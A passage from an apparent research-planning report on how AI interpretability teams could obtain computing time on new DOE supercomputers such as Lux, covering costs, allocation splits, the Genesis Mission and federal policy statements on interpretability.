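The same hardware is available commercially. Oracle's *AMD Instinct MI355X on OCI performance technical details* describes renting servers with eight MI355X GPUs. The worked study would need about 400 to 750 GPU-hours on them, which would cost $1,200 to $2,300 at $3 per GPU-hour and no more than $7,500 at $10. Newer GPUs make DOE's machines more suitable for the study, but they also make it cheaper to run the study elsewhere. A team hoping to use Lux could first debug its software on one of these servers.

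### Who pays and who gets the time

DOE used to buy its large computers outright, but for Lux and Discovery it has a $1 billion deal with AMD, according to Roach. OLCF calls AMD a co-investor in Lux. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again*, the companies design, build and help finance the machines while Oak Ridge provides the site and operates them, which gets the government new hardware sooner and gives the companies a place to prove that it works.

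Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) originally gave Oracle's cloud business a role in Lux, but Lockwood notes that references to Oracle quietly disappeared around early 2026. He understands that AMD, which helped build Lux, will buy time on it from the laboratory at a rate that covers its costs.

OLCF gives the division of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year:

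| Share | Who uses it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Half | The Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to use AI in science | For accelerating scientific discovery |
| Half | AMD and other public or private partners | Paid, at DOE's rate for user facilities |

These two halves leave no stated share for INCITE, ALCC or any other open competition, whereas INCITE alone can award most of Frontier's time.

The paid half has some advantages for a safety team. Projects can start in any month, so there is no annual deadline, and they can run for six months to five years. The time is for proprietary use, so a team could presumably keep a dangerous result private.

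The problem is that partners must commit to a minimum of 175,000 node-hours per six months, which is at least 1,800 times what the worked study needs. That minimum would cost $4.2 million at $3 per GPU-hour, although DOE's rate may be different. Even training the suite of 1,395 SAEs on 16 billion tokens each would use only about two-thirds of the node-hours.

A safety team could also get time through AMD, which will use part of the paid half for its own development and testing. AMD will make some of it available to new partners and help them tune their software. It has a commercial interest in showing that large open models run well on its GPUs, so a safety team could offer to make *vLLM-Lens* or nnsight work properly on the MI355X in return for a small amount of computing time. There seems to be no published example of such an arrangement.

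The terms at Argonne are vaguer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promises "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but gives no amounts or percentages. It says scientists "from Argonne and across the country" will have access to new AI capabilities and researchers will train frontier models for open science on Equinox and Solstice, but it doesn't explain how to apply.

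Doudna looks more like a traditional DOE machine. insideHPC's *DOE Announces ‘Doudna’ Dell-NVIDIA Supercomputer at NERSC* (2025) describes it as serving over 11,000 researchers, and NERSC already accepts general proposals all year.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the national laboratories' computers, datasets, AI models and automated experiments. The priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. DOE had 270 days from the order to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one national challenge. Outside groups take part through agreements with DOE, which must set rules for vetting them, sharing data and dividing intellectual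 property.

*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported a $5 billion funding step in July 2026, eight months after the mission began. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* lists Lux and Discovery among the core systems, along with a shared data and computing service called the American Science Cloud and a network of automated laboratories. The mission's consortium includes companies and universities, so it is a natural first contact for a safety team.

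Oak Ridge says the mission is meant to speed up discovery, strengthen national security and advance energy innovation. For these purposes, AI serves mainly as a tool for other sciences. A proposal to study Kimi's internal features would therefore fit poorly, but one to check whether an AI model that designs reactor materials is reasoning soundly would fit quite well. Both projects could use the same capture and SAE software.

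### What the government has said about interpretability

The federal government has endorsed interpretability research but gave the leading role to agencies other than DOE. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a section titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The plan argues that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a development programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and NSF.

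The plan lists DOE as one of several agencies that should organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, and as one of those that should develop the science of evaluating models. None of this reserves supercomputer time for interpretability, but an applicant can cite the plan as a White House document that names the field as a priority. That could help with a DOE programme manager who is unfamiliar with interpretability research.

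Some DOE researchers make the same argument. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory quotes Menon, its computer scientist whose group studied how language models handle parallel code, as saying of these models that "we don't really understand how they are doing it". She added that trust and reliability are extremely important because the laboratory's codes make decisions that affect lives. This is probably the strongest argument for using Genesis time on interpretability, because it is based on a problem DOE already has.

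### Will outside researchers get a share?

Supporters see the new machines as public computing finally built for AI. Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, said in DOE's announcement that the laboratory was preparing thousands of researchers to use Equinox and Solstice. Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer “Discovery” and AI cluster “Lux”* describes Lux as a "multi-tenant cloud-like platform", which sounds much closer to what interpretability researchers need than a batch queue. SiliconANGLE cites a Reuters report that officials hope for "many" more such partnerships.

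Some doubt that much of the machines' time will go to independent science. Lockwood writes that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will be, or exactly what research it is for. A company that helps pay for a machine will expect to use it, and DOE will need the remaining time for its own missions.

The limited evidence so far favours the sceptics. Every node-hour on Lux goes either to Genesis or to paying users. One of the first users to announce its plans, the company Arena Physica, will work with AMD to train a model that predicts electromagnetic fields for chip and communications design. EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026) reports that the company hasn't disclosed its start date or how much time it will get. This is only one company, and the Genesis projects may turn out to be much more varied.

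The Genesis half provides 1.75 million node-hours a year. At peak BF16 rates, that equals about 23 million node-hours on Frontier, more than ALCC expected to award there for 2026–27. The worked study would use only about 0.005% of the Genesis half, so for a safety team that could join a funded Genesis project, asking for a share seems more realistic than buying time.

The choice of model would still matter. Lux has the same level of security controls as Frontier and belongs to the same laboratory, so a team should expect the same restrictions on Chinese models. Genesis managers may prefer an American model anyway. Inkling or Muse Spark Open would fit on one Lux node even in BF16, with memory left over.

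Teams without a Genesis partner may have a better chance of getting time on the machines that open later. Doudna should be available through NERSC's usual proposal process in 2027. Discovery could eventually replace Frontier in INCITE and ALCC, but by 2028 the largest open-weight models will probably be several generations newer than K3.1 Pro.
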